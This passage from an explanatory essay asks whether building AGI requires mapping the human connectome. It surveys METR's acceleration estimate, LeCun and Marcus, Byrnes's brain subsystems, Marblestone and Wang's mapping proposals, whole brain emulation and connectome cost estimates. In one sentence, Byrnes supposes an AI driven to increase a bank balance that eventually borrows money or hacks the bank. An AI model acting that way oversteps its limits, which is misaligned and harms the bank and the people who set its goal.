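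AI progress may also be speeding up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR investigation of Anthropic (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. If so, AI developers have a growing chance of reaching AGI before anyone maps a human brain. That outcome isn't certain, because AI could also speed up brain mapping, where software already does most of the tracing.

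### LeCun, Marcus and the limits of current systems

Some prominent researchers think current methods won't reach AGI. LeCun, who helped invent convolutional networks, argues that a system trained mainly to predict text lacks a good model of the physical world, and so cannot reliably foresee what its actions will do. He points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about twenty hours of practice. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that learns to predict the important features of what will happen next, ignoring details nobody could predict, and uses those predictions to plan.

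Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks generalise unreliably when a problem differs from their training data. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he recommended combining them with built-in knowledge about the world and with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit facts and rules.

Astra's behaviour on ARC-AGI-3 weakens both objections somewhat. In its notes, it recorded the rules of a game, the positions of objects and its own plans in a compact code it had made up. In a different setup, where it could run programs, it handled a maze game by writing separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. This looks much like building a model of an unfamiliar world. Marcus could reasonably reply that a network that writes and runs programs is already a hybrid of the kind he recommends,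 and LeCun could reasonably reply that a small game with fixed rules is nothing like a busy road.

Even if LeCun and Marcus are right about language models, their criticisms count against only one way of building AGI. LeCun proposes a different architecture and objective, and Marcus proposes a hybrid design. Engineers could build either one without tracing synapses. Anyone who uses these criticisms to argue that AGI requires a connectome has to explain why these other designs would also fail.

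### The gaps in data and energy

A stronger reason to study the brain is that people seem to learn from far less data. Meta said that it trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who read 250 words a minute, day and night, for 80 years would get through

250 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 80 ≈ 10.5 billion words,

about a thousandth as many. Real children get by with much less. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, assume that a 13-year-old has met fewer than 100 million words, which makes the gap more than a hundred thousandfold.

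Counting only words may overstate the gap, because children also see, hear and touch things. LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, which comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, in the same range as the text used to train a large language model. But much of what the eyes send is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk and reason, so the amount of visual data can't be the whole explanation.

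Astra's low action counts don't close the gap either, because they show only that it can learn a new game quickly after its training. A person also starts the game with years of experience, but that experience included far less text.

The difference in energy is also large. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses around 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a 2020 language model, took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, nearly 370 times as much. ARC Prize calculates that the energy a person's brain uses on each game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, whereas Astra's full test runs cost thousands of dollars. Those costs aren't directly comparable, because Astra's cover many games and include whatever the provider charges beyond electricity. The training comparison is also imperfect, because developers can copy a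 trained model for millions of users, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

Even with these qualifications, the brain almost certainly has something that current AI lacks. Whether a wiring map would help find it depends on what it is. If it is a better learning algorithm, researchers would probably find out more by recording brain activity in animals while they learn, because a wiring map doesn't show the algorithm. If children learn efficiently because they choose what to look at and test their guesses, psychologists can study that by watching children. If evolution supplied useful structure from birth, a map could be a real help. Adam Marblestone's suggestion that evolution supplied better reward functions is one reason to map a few chosen parts of the brain.

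Much of the brain's advantage in energy efficiency seems to come from its hardware. Neurons fire rarely, and synapses store information in the same place where they process it, while ordinary computers use a lot of power moving data between memory and processor. Engineers knew this without a connectome and have already built experimental chips on the same principles. A detailed map might suggest further savings, but a machine could use far more power than a brain and still be AGI, unless the definition limits electricity use. ARC Prize's definition requires human efficiency, but ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency in actions, and by that measure Astra already does better than the median person.

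The two gaps are therefore a decent argument that brain research could be useful to AI. They don't show that a connectome is necessary, because engineers might close the gaps in some other way or reach AGI without closing them.

### What would settle the matter

An AGI built without brain maps would refute the claim that a connectome is necessary, but only if people agreed that it was AGI. They might not, because one definition covers only computer tasks while another requires any skill a human can learn. It would help if both sides agreed in advance on a definition and a set of tests that included the kind of everyday work Epoch's models failed at.

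They would also have to agree on what "without brain maps" means. Language models are trained on text that may well include papers on fly and worm connectomes. That shouldn't count as using a connectome unless the information shaped the system's design. A harder case would be an AI system that used connectome data to design an AGI. Even then, the data would be necessary only if no other information could have led to a working design.

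Continued failure to build AGI without a connectome would prove much less. If nobody has built AGI by 2050, the cause could be a missing algorithm, a shortage of data or electricity, or governments that stopped companies from trying. If a team then succeeded using a complete connectome, that would show the connectome was useful, but other teams might have succeeded without it, given more time. Anyone who claims that a connectome is necessary has to explain why general intelligence depends on wiring that engineers could never find by training or design, and the shortcomings of current AI don't explain that.

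## The case for mapping a few chosen parts

Even if developers can build AGI without a connectome, a map of the right part of the brain might show them something that training would not. Steven Byrnes, who argues that engineers can ignore much of the brain's detail, makes an exception for the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two small structures deep in the brain. He thinks mapping them would reveal a great deal, while mapping the much larger cortex would reveal little. On this view, which part researchers map matters far more than how much of the brain they map.

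### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into parts that "learn from scratch" and parts that don't. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a post he last revised in January 2026, he says a part learns from scratch if its signals are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning. An artificial network that starts with random weights fits this definition, as does a blank flash drive. The genome still supplies the part's learning algorithm, its large-scale layout and settings such as how fast it learns, so the part isn't a blank slate.

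Byrnes uses the term "learning subsystem" for all the parts of the brain that learn from scratch. He puts it at more than 90% of the brain's volume, with the cortex and the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, making up about 80% and the cerebellum about 10%. The remaining part, less than 10%, is the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits work from birth because the genome specifies them. This share is close to the popular ten percent figure only by coincidence. Byrnes is estimating the size of one particular part, and he doesn't think any tenth of the brain would do.

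*Two subsystems*, another post in the same series, gives the example of a mouse that sees a dark shape growing larger overhead. The shape is often a bird coming for it, so the mouse has to run the first time this happens. Evolution could not have built this reflex into the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its categories from what the mouse sees. The genome can't specify in advance which cortical neurons will represent a growing dark shape, so it can't connect them to the neurons for running away. The brainstem has a separate visual system, and the genome can lay out its circuits before the mouse has seen anything.

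Byrnes compares these circuits to "business logic", the programmer's term for code that handles specific practical rules, such as which forms a company in Texas must attach to its tax return. The brain's rules include getting goosebumps when cold and, when the body is undernourished, feeling hungry, reducing fertility and rewarding the cortex for finding food. Even a simple-looking rule can take a lot of circuitry. To swallow, for example, a brainstem circuit has to activate dozens of muscles in the right order while tracking breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway (Chen and Macosko, 2026, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*).

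The steering subsystem is named for another of its jobs, supplying the rewards that train the learning subsystem. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs vaguely similar algorithms in squirrels and people. In his account, they learn different skills because their brainstems reward different things, such as burying nuts for a squirrel and gaining social status for a person. He admits this is oversimplified.

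### What a map of each part would show

Byrnes (2023) applies this division to brain mapping in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). If the cortex learns from scratch, a cortical connectome mostly records what one person or animal has learned. It is like having a language model's trained weights without the training code. The weights are only indirect evidence of how the model was trained. Neuroscientists have already published a huge number of papers on the structure of the cortex, so Byrnes expects more data on cortical wiring to add only slightly to what they know about its learning algorithm.

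The wiring of the hypothalamus and brainstem should be more informative, because much of it comes from the genome. A map showing that cells that detect a growing dark shape connect to cells that make the mouse run would reveal part of the design. Byrnes expects to find hundreds of specific circuits like this. Researchers have mostly traced only those that matter for a well-studied disease, such as the hunger circuits, which are well known because of obesity. A cheap connectome would cover the neglected ones too.

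Byrnes doesn't think the wiring would be enough even here. People would still have to interpret the circuits and run more experiments, and it would help to know which neuropeptide receptors each cell has. This work could take a long time, judging by his own example of the lobster's ganglion, which still puzzles researchers even though they have its complete wiring diagram.

Byrnes argues for mapping part of the brain to make AGI safer, which gives no reason to think that anyone needs the map to build AGI. He wants to find the circuits behind compassion and other social drives, ideally in human tissue, so that developers can give an AGI something similar. He believes that the learning algorithms of the cortex are the main ingredient of human intelligence, and that people would start building superhuman AGI almost as soon as they understood these algorithms. He hopes this happens later, so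 that researchers have more time to work on safety, and therefore counts it as an advantage of connectomics that it would do little to reveal them.

### Marblestone's list of constraints

Adam Marblestone, who runs the nonprofit Convergent Research and used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about what cortical wiring could reveal. In a December 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he said that neuroscientists should describe the brain in the terms engineers use for an AI system: architecture (how the parts connect), learning rule (how the connections change), initialization (how the connections start out) and objectives (what learning is supposed to improve).

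Marblestone took this idea partly from a paper by Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording, *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* As he explains it, a network trained to predict stock prices might do calculations too complicated for anyone ever to describe in full. But the people who trained it could still explain how it came to do them, because they would know its architecture, training data and objective. He wants the same kind of explanation for the cortex, and says he doesn't need to know how a brain computes "Golden Gate Bridge", only how it learned to.

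Marblestone thinks researchers have paid too little attention to learning objectives. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes his view, held since 2016, that evolution probably built many specialised cost functions (scores that learning reduces) to train different parts of the cortex. Some might switch on only at a certain age. A language model, by contrast, has one simple objective in pre-training. If Marblestone is right, this difference could help explain why children need so much less text than language models do.

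Marblestone uses a theory of Byrnes's to explain how an innate objective could apply to things that didn't exist when the objective evolved, such as spoken English. Suppose an innate circuit makes people flinch when something small and dark skitters towards them. Other neurons, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch shortly before it happens. They get their input from the cortex, which has learned what a spider is, so after a while the words "there's a spider on your back" are enough to activate them. The steering subsystem can then treat the prediction as a sign of something bad, although it has no circuit for understanding English.

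This theory predicts that a connectome will show groups of neurons that receive many different signals from the cortex along with a specific signal from one innate circuit, such as the one for flinching. There should be a group like this for each important innate reaction. If careful mapping of the right regions found no such groups, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

Patel asked why seeing every neuron would reveal the learning algorithm. Marblestone replied that it more or less wouldn't for researchers who want to simulate everything from the bottom up without a theory. But researchers already have candidate theories. Some think the cortex approximates backpropagation, for example, and others think it learns differently. Marblestone described the connectome as "a huge number of additional constraints" that would help researchers choose between these theories.

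### A constraint worked through

As one example, Marblestone says that nobody knows whether the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and self-control, connects to the auditory cortex in the same way as it does to the visual cortex. To find out, researchers could trace thousands of axons from the prefrontal cortex to each sensory area. They would record which layers the axons end in, which types of cell they contact and how many synapses they make, and do the same for the axons that run back to the prefrontal cortex.

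The result would help decide between two hypotheses. The "shared plan" hypothesis is that hearing and vision evolved with the same wiring plan and differ mainly because the ears and eyes send different signals. The "special plan" hypothesis is that hearing evolved some wiring of its own, perhaps to support language. Marblestone thinks language may have needed a few new connections between auditory regions and memory regions, so the special plan is a realistic possibility.

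Suppose the two wiring patterns have a 90% chance of matching if there is a shared plan and a 30% chance if there is a special one. (These numbers are made up.) If researchers think the hypotheses are equally likely and then find a match, the odds become

0.9 / 0.3 = 3 to 1

in favour of a shared plan, which is a probability of 75%. If the patterns don't match, the odds become 0.7 / 0.1, or 7 to 1, in favour of a special plan.

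One result like this is weak evidence, but ten independent results that each favoured the same hypothesis by 3 to 1 would give combined odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1. A connectome could supply far more than ten comparisons, which is why Marblestone prefers it to a long series of separate experiments.

Real comparisons would be less informative than this because they wouldn't be independent. The same rules of development shape many connections, so ten matches could all have one cause. The method also fails if the correct theory isn't on the list. Marblestone mentions that the neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks the concepts of AI and psychology are the wrong ones for describing the brain. If he is right, researchers could end up using the constraints to choose the best of several bad theories.

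Two different learning algorithms could also run on the same wiring. A match between hearing and vision would therefore be evidence about the brain's architecture, but not about whether the cortex uses anything like backpropagation. A map of the hypothalamus and brainstem would not help with this comparison, which requires mapping the long axons that run between distant parts of the cortex.

### What Marblestone would map

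Marblestone told Patel, speaking of the human brain, "I'm not sure you need every neuron." He wants to map a human steering subsystem, a whole mouse brain, and the whole brains of several other mammals with different social instincts. Researchers could then compare a mouse, a shrew and a small primate to look for circuits that differ along with the animals' behaviour. The mouse map would include long connections across the cortex, although neuroscientists disagree about how closely a mouse's prefrontal cortex corresponds to a person's.

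Existing maps are of little help in understanding the steering subsystem. Marblestone and Payne complain in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that the fragments mapped so far leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. The human sample H01 and the large MICrONS mouse sample both come from the cortex, the part Byrnes expects to be least informative.

E11 Bio, the main connectomics project that Marblestone's organisation supports, is trying to cut the cost of a mouse connectome to the low tens of millions of dollars. Marblestone says Wellcome put the cost of the first one at several billion. E11's method, which uses light microscopes, would also produce a molecularly annotated connectome. Marblestone treats a human brain as about 1,000 times the size of a mouse brain. If a mouse connectome cost $10 million to $30 million and costs rose in proportion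 to brain size, a whole human connectome would cost $10 billion to $30 billion. Mapping a steering subsystem that took up a full tenth of the human brain would cost $1 billion to $3 billion.

Marblestone expects that a focused effort could make significant progress for between hundreds of millions and a few billion dollars. That fits the arithmetic only if E11 reaches its target, and he has an interest in people believing it will.

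Researchers probably wouldn't save much money by mapping only a sample of the steering subsystem. Chen and Macosko argue that the learning subsystem grew by repeating a few modules, whereas the steering subsystem grew by adding new cell types for particular jobs. They conclude that researchers may not be able to rely on shared circuit principles in the steering subsystem and will have to describe its circuits exhaustively. A partial map could easily miss a circuit that occurs only once, so anyone who wants the full set of innate drives needs a nearly complete map of the steering subsystem, which is a small part of the brain.

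### The case for the prefrontal cortex

Xiao-Jing Wang, a neuroscientist at New York University, chooses the prefrontal cortex, which Byrnes would leave until later. *Toward a foundational brain model of intelligence* (Wang, 2026) proposes a computer model that combines a connectome with information about cell types and learns to do many cognitive tasks. Its combined performance on the tasks would be a measure of its intelligence. The prefrontal cortex would be at the model's core because reasoning and planning depend on it and because brain scans consistently show activity there when people take intelligence tests. Wang hopes the model will lead to new algorithms for human-like AI.

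One of his examples is a network that learned a card-sorting task. It had to pick the card that matched a reference card in either shape or colour, but the rule was hidden and sometimes changed, so it had to infer the rule from whether its answers were right. One module, representing the prefrontal cortex, kept track of the rule, and another chose the card. The network included three types of inhibitory cell found in the brain. After training, one of these types, called SST cells, helped let the relevant feature through and block the other. When the researchers switched off the model's SST cells, it did no better than chance.

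This explains in detail how a brain might switch between rules, and an engineer could borrow the idea. But the researchers reached it by combining known cell types with ordinary machine learning, so they didn't need a synapse-level map.

Wang's main example of combining a connectome with training is a model of the macaque cortex. It learned to judge whether two shapes, shown one after the other, were the same, while the connections between its areas stayed close to the strengths that anatomists had measured in monkeys. Those measurements come from tracers, so they don't show the wiring between individual neurons. Wang calls the model a "baby step", and he gives no evidence that the realistic connections made it more intelligent.

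The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, an essay by a former manager of the MICrONS programme, is more ambitious. It proposes a private research institute with at least $1 billion to start. The essay predicts that the institute could map the circuits behind decision-making in several species within five years, then use the principles it found to build language models that reason better. It doesn't explain how to turn a principle of brain wiring into a change to a language model, and that step could easily be harder than making the map.

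Decision-making circuits may also be hard to locate. Wang cites recordings from mice in which signals related to decisions appeared across much of the brain. He still thinks areas specialise, but he thinks a function such as decision-making belongs to a group of areas working together. Mapping that whole group would be a much bigger project than mapping one region.

| Proposal | What to map | Purpose |
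|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Hypothalamus and brainstem, ideally human | Give AGI human-like social drives |
| Marblestone | A mouse brain, a human steering subsystem, other mammals' brains | Choose among theories of learning and reward |
| Wang | Connections and cell types, centred on the prefrontal cortex | Find algorithms for reasoning and self-control |
| The Transmitter | Decision-making circuits in several species | Improve reasoning in language models |

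### Disagreement about the division

Byrnes and Wang both think the cortex is central to human intelligence, but they choose different parts of the brain to map because they disagree about what the cortex's wiring would reveal. Byrnes expects mostly the results of learning, while Wang expects a design that engineers can use. If Wang is right, a map of the prefrontal cortex might help people build AGI. If Byrnes is right, that map would be little help, and a map of the steering subsystem would mainly help people control an AGI's goals.

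Byrnes's argument depends on the cortex learning from scratch, which many researchers doubt. He lists some of them in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker think that evolution built specialised abilities into the mind, and Byrnes expects them to reject his view of the cortex. Other researchers compare evolution to pre-training, which implies that a baby's cortex already does useful things. If either group is right, some of the cortex's wiring is innate, and a map of the cortex would reveal more of the brain's design than Byrnes expects.

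Some evidence supports his view. Several researchers who study newborns conclude that structures below the cortex control most of the babies' movements. Different areas of the cortex also look broadly alike while doing very different jobs, which makes sense if they all run a similar learning algorithm on different inputs. But the newborn evidence is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn, and scientists have argued for decades about whether newborns really imitate adults who stick out their tongues.

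Byrnes says most of his confidence comes from how well his assumptions have helped him explain other facts about the brain, which is hard for others to check. He has also had to redraw the boundary between the subsystems. He first put the pallidum, a group of structures deep in the forebrain, in the learning subsystem, but later decided it didn't belong there.

The division also resembles the "triune brain", a discredited theory in which evolution added newer layers on top of an old reptilian brain. Byrnes agrees that this theory is wrong, and he divides the brain by what the parts do, not by their age. He thinks the earliest vertebrates already had simple versions of both subsystems. Chen and Macosko make the same distinction and support it with maps of the mouse brain, where the deep structures have the greatest variety of cell types. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and it isn't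 fully independent support because they thank Byrnes for inspiring the idea.

### How many drives an AGI needs

Even if the division is right, a capable machine may need very little of the steering subsystem. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes separates the drives plausibly necessary for general intelligence from the rest. He thinks an AGI that learned like a brain would need curiosity early in its training, because it would have no other reason to explore. It might also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology. Without one, it could spend its time looking for patterns in clouds.

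Engineers could probably supply these drives without a brain map. AI researchers have already used artificial curiosity to beat *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game that earlier programs had failed at because it gives so few rewards. To make a system pay attention to language, Byrnes suggests adding a program that detects human speech and rewards the system for listening, which he considers trivial to build with today's tools.

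Byrnes puts social drives such as sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness among those that AGI can do without. His example is high-functioning sociopaths, who can understand science and carry out elaborate plans although they seem to lack some of the usual social drives. If a machine could do everything they can, he says, people would call it AGI. Developers could also invent drives that no animal has, such as a drive to increase a bank balance. Byrnes thinks that drive would work for a while and then go badly wrong, when the system became clever enough to borrow money or hack the bank.

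Marblestone's ideas about learning could make the steering subsystem more important than this. If evolution's objectives are the reason children learn from so little data, developers who copied them might build AGI sooner or more cheaply. But he told Patel that language models had learned language without eye contact or the other social behaviour that helps babies learn it. He thinks people could probably build extremely powerful systems without most of the brain's reward functions, and that the main reason to study those functions is to make AI safe.

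A map would also have to be finished in time to be useful. Marblestone grants that connectomics is not very relevant if AI transforms the world within a few years. He guessed that the transformation would take about ten years, and thought that his mapping programme could finish by then only with "a really big push". He also said that he had no strong argument that language models couldn't reach AGI. METR later estimated that AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, which suggests that the mappers may have less than ten years.

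Byrnes expects developers to ignore social drives until they have an AGI running, and then rush to work out how to add them. For a map of the steering subsystem to be ready by then, someone would have to start on it years earlier.

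## The case that the complete wiring is needed

Mapping only part of the brain helps to build AGI only if people can learn something from that part that they can use in a machine of their own design. If nobody works out how the brain produces intelligence, engineers could still try to copy a brain, but they would need the complete wiring because they wouldn't know which connections matter.

The neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman gives a separate reason to want the complete wiring. He doubts that anyone can reduce a brain to principles short enough for a person to grasp. If he is right, there may be no such principles to find in a sample of the wiring.

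### Copying a brain without understanding it

Researchers call the copying plan whole brain emulation. The aim is to scan one particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), who drew up a roadmap for this in *Whole Brain Emulation*, distinguish emulation from simulation. An emulation reproduces the internal steps that cause a system's behaviour, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour itself. For example, a chatbot that writes just like a particular person would be a simulation of her.

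The economist Robin Hanson explains the appeal of emulating a brain in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. Someone who wants to run an old program on a new computer can watch what the program does, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or they can write an emulator, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and run the original program without understanding it. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) calls an emulated person an "em" and imagines an employer training one em for a job, then copying it a million times. A working em would count as AGI under almost any definition, since it could learn whatever the scanned person could.

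The first step is to scan the brain, which most people at the Oxford workshop thought would require a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The microscope that photographed H01 already had a finer resolution than that. The obstacle is size, because a human brain has about 1.2 million times the volume of H01.

Software then has to trace the cells, find the synapses and identify each cell's type. The type matters because two cells with the same connections can respond differently to the same signals. Hanson, in a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, therefore asks for a scan with spatial and chemical detail. Electron microscopes don't readily provide the chemical detail.

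Next, researchers need a model of each cell type that describes how the cell takes in signals, how its internal state changes, and what signals it sends out. The model also has to describe how synapses change with experience, or the em could never form a new memory. The computer then copies the right model for each neuron in the scan, adjusts each copy to fit what the scan shows about that cell, and connects the copies according to the map.

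Finally, the computer has to run all this along with a simulated body and surroundings. The emulation needs both, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental problems within days. A complete brain map might still leave out something the emulation needs, since the spinal cord also learns. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an emulation with somebody else's spinal cord could be practically paralysed for months of its own time while it adapted. Scanning the person's own spinal cord too would add little work, because it has only about 13.5 million neurons.

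The largest simulation so far needed a great deal of computing power, even though it left out most of the brain's detail. The Fudan University model, with 86 billion neurons, used 14,012 graphics processors and took about ten hours to produce five minutes of brain activity, according to Schons. *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's later essay for Asimov Press, says the model averaged 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times fewer than a real brain.

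### How much detail a copy needs

Nobody can copy every atom of a brain, so emulation works only if some of the detail doesn't matter. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption "scale separation". A programmer can emulate an old computer by keeping track of its ones and zeros, because small variations in the electric currents don't change them. But in turbulent water, tiny eddies affect large ones, so a model that ignores the tiny ones soon goes wrong.

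Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible if small-scale details affect the brain's large-scale behavior the way they do in turbulent water. There is some reason to think they do, since stimulating a single neuron can sometimes change an animal's decision. But real brains are noisy, so an emulation only has to behave as the original plausibly could have, rather than exactly as it would have.

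"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists eleven levels of detail, from whole brain regions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the roadmap, most people expected emulation to need a level between the fourth and the sixth. The fourth includes when each neuron fires and the changing state of its synapses. The fifth adds ion channels and voltages, and the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Even the fourth level requires a map of individual connections, which MRI is too coarse to provide.

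Sandberg and Bostrom propose finding the right level of detail by trial and error, starting with small nervous systems and moving through insects or snails to mice, larger mammals and then people. They suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether its emulation remembers what it learned. Today's worm and fly simulations are far from reliably passing such a test.

### Whether the copy has to be complete

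Ten percent of the wiring is clearly too little for emulation. An engineer who understood the missing ninety percent could design a replacement for it, but emulation is meant to work without that understanding.

"Complete" is probably too strong, though. Sandberg and Bostrom's own list of requirements includes software to fill in data that the scan loses or damages. H01's synapse detector missed about a third of the inhibitory synapses in the axons that people checked, and nobody knows yet whether an emulation with that many gaps would think slightly worse or not work at all.

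How much of the wiring is needed also depends on what the copy is for. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation of an individual, which keeps most of that person's memories and skills, from a "species generic" one, which behaves and learns like a human being but not like anyone in particular. AGI needs only the generic kind, so a team might combine scans from several people or fill gaps in a scan with wiring typical of each region. That would be useless to someone hoping to live on as an emulation, but it might not matter to someone who wanted a capable machine.

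The bigger limitation is that emulation is only one way to build AGI. Hanson's comparison with old software shows this. A company with an obsolete accounting program can emulate it, but it can also buy a different one. AI developers are trying to do the equivalent of buying a new program. The emulation argument therefore shows that AGI requires something close to the full connectome only if all other approaches fail, and it gives no reason to expect that they will.

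Hanson expected emulation to come first. Judging by the rate of progress at the time, he assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level ability when ems arrived, which he thought might happen within a century or so. His forecast looks much less likely now, because nobody has emulated even a mouse, while AI systems such as Astra have come much further. Even in 2016, he was claiming only that emulation would arrive sooner, not that AGI was impossible without a connectome.

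### Lichtman's doubt about principles

In Nautilus' *Neuroscience's Existential Crisis* (2021), a young neuroscientist asks Lichtman whether people will ever have a holistic understanding of the brain. He says no, because language presents one idea after another, while millions of things happen in a brain at the same time. He thinks hypotheses can come later, and that brain researchers should worry less about testing neat ideas and more about describing what is there, as astronomers do with the Hubble telescope.

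Jain and Lichtman later traced the difficulty to evolution. Over millions of years, random mutations became useful tweaks or clumsy fixes, and these piled up. This makes a brain hard to reverse engineer if the goal is a simple model that a person can interpret. They propose a different standard, under which researchers understand a circuit if they can do three things:

1. Simulate its activity under a wide range of conditions.
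2. Predict what would change if someone silenced certain neurons, cut connections or altered the strength of synapses.
3. Generate artificial wiring diagrams that nobody can tell from real ones by their statistics, and perhaps not by how they function either.

An AI model that passed all three tests would be enough, even if no one could explain the circuit in words and people found the model as baffling as the brain.

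If the brain's abilities depend on a huge number of unrelated tweaks, a tenth of the wiring would miss many of them, and no short list of principles could replace the missing ones. Explaining or copying a brain might then require mapping nearly all of it. This possibility seriously challenges the claim that a small sample would reveal the brain's principles.

People can build things they can't explain, as the developers of language models do, so someone who wanted to build AGI wouldn't necessarily have to understand the brain. Lichtman told Nautilus that a machine with the same wiring as a human brain would be scary, and that people wouldn't understand how it worked any better than they understand deep learning.

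A defender of the complete map could reply that language models are the wrong comparison. Perhaps general intelligence consists of thousands of separate tricks, which evolution took half a billion years to find, and a simple training procedure will never discover them all. That is possible, but a trained network also contains a vast number of tricks that no one put there by hand, so the question is whether training can find enough of them. The brain's complexity doesn't answer that question, because two machines can both be too complicated to explain without having the same parts.

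Jain and Lichtman's third test even counts against the need for a complete map. They hope that AI will learn the "grammatical rules" of neural wiring from existing data and then generate new connectomes. If those connectomes also worked like real ones, a team could generate a human-like brain after mapping only enough tissue to learn the rules. Jain and Lichtman don't propose building AGI this way, and today's data are nowhere near enough. Still, they seem to doubt only that the rules are simple enough for people to understand.

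They also think that connectomes could inspire AI that needs less data and energy. They suggest, for example, searching the cortex for circuits that do something like the attention operation in transformers. These are reasons a connectome could be useful, but neither they nor Lichtman, in his interview, says that AGI requires one.

### What a complete map would cost

In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published the best-known estimate for mapping a mammal's connectome, that of a mouse. According to Asimov Press, twenty electron microscopes would run continuously for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million. People would then correct the software's tracing errors, which would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project would take up to 17 years.

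E11 Bio (2024), which is developing a rival method, adapted the same estimate and included $400 million a year for two years to align the images and trace the cells, for a total of $8 billion to $22 billion. E11 says that proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the cost, but on these figures it would be about 86% of the low total and 95% of the high one. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take roughly 100,000 person-years with the methods of the time and says that researchers must reduce this.

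Schons now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million. His estimate in Asimov Press depends on expansion microscopy, E11's protein barcodes and Google's tracing tool, PATHFINDER. The barcodes would give each neuron its own colour, making it easier to follow, and PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour.

The PATHFINDER figure makes it possible to check how much work would be left. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, or 5 × 10¹¹ cubic micrometres, so proofreading it would take

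5 × 10¹¹ / 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours.

If those are hours of human work, and a person works 2,000 hours a year, that is about 3,700 person-years, far fewer than 100,000. But Wellcome's figures imply that a person-year costs at least $70,000, so the proofreading alone would still cost about $260 million. The $100 million estimate therefore seems to depend on the barcodes removing most of the remaining work, and nobody has yet shown that they can do this across a whole mouse brain.

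Scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost around $100 billion, according to an informal estimate from 2026. The estimate starts from a mouse brain scan that uses twenty microscopes for four years, or 80 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, so it would take about 190,000 microscope-years. If each microscope lasted four years, the project would need 48,000 of them. At $2 million each, they would cost $96 billion, but prices range from $500,000 to $10 million, so the total could be several times lower or higher.

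*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* supports the same order of magnitude. With $100 million worth of the fastest electron microscopes it considers, scanning a human brain would take 1,667 years, and replacing the microscopes every four years would cost about $42 billion in total. With $100 million worth of light microscopes and expanded tissue, the scan would take 34 years, so finishing in one year would take about $3.4 billion worth of microscopes. The light-microscope estimate combines results that different laboratories achieved separately. No one has used the whole method on a brain, and there is still no good way to cut expanded tissue into pieces without losing connections.

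| Brain and method | What the estimate covers | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, electron microscopes | Imaging, tracing and proofreading | $8 billion to $22 billion | Up to 17 years | Wellcome's estimate, from Asimov Press and E11 Bio |
| Mouse, expansion microscopy | Whole map | About $100 million | About 5 years | Asimov Press |
| Human, electron microscopes | Imaging only | Around $100 billion | About 4 years with 48,000 microscopes | Informal estimate, 2026 |
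| Human, electron microscopes | Imaging only | $100 million for the first set of microscopes | 1,667 years | *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* |
| Human, expansion microscopy | Imaging only | $100 million for the first set of microscopes | 34 years | *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* |

None of the human figures includes turning the images into a wiring diagram. Schons says that mapping a mouse neuron from start to finish currently costs more than $1,000. At that price, mapping the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost more than $86 trillion. At PATHFINDER's speed, the proofreading would take nearly nine million person-years. A human connectome is therefore infeasible until software can do practically all of the tracing and checking. Even then, the computing and storage would be expensive,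 but not absurdly so. *Comparative prospects* puts the cost of storing the raw images at about $2.3 billion, at 2023 prices for hard disks.

The 2024 paper suggests that mapping the human connectome with expansion microscopy might become feasible in 25 to 50 years, though it describes this estimate as highly uncertain. Schons expects the first human brain emulation within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

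### Which would come first

If governments paid for all this, the main objection would be that somebody would build another kind of AGI long before they finished.

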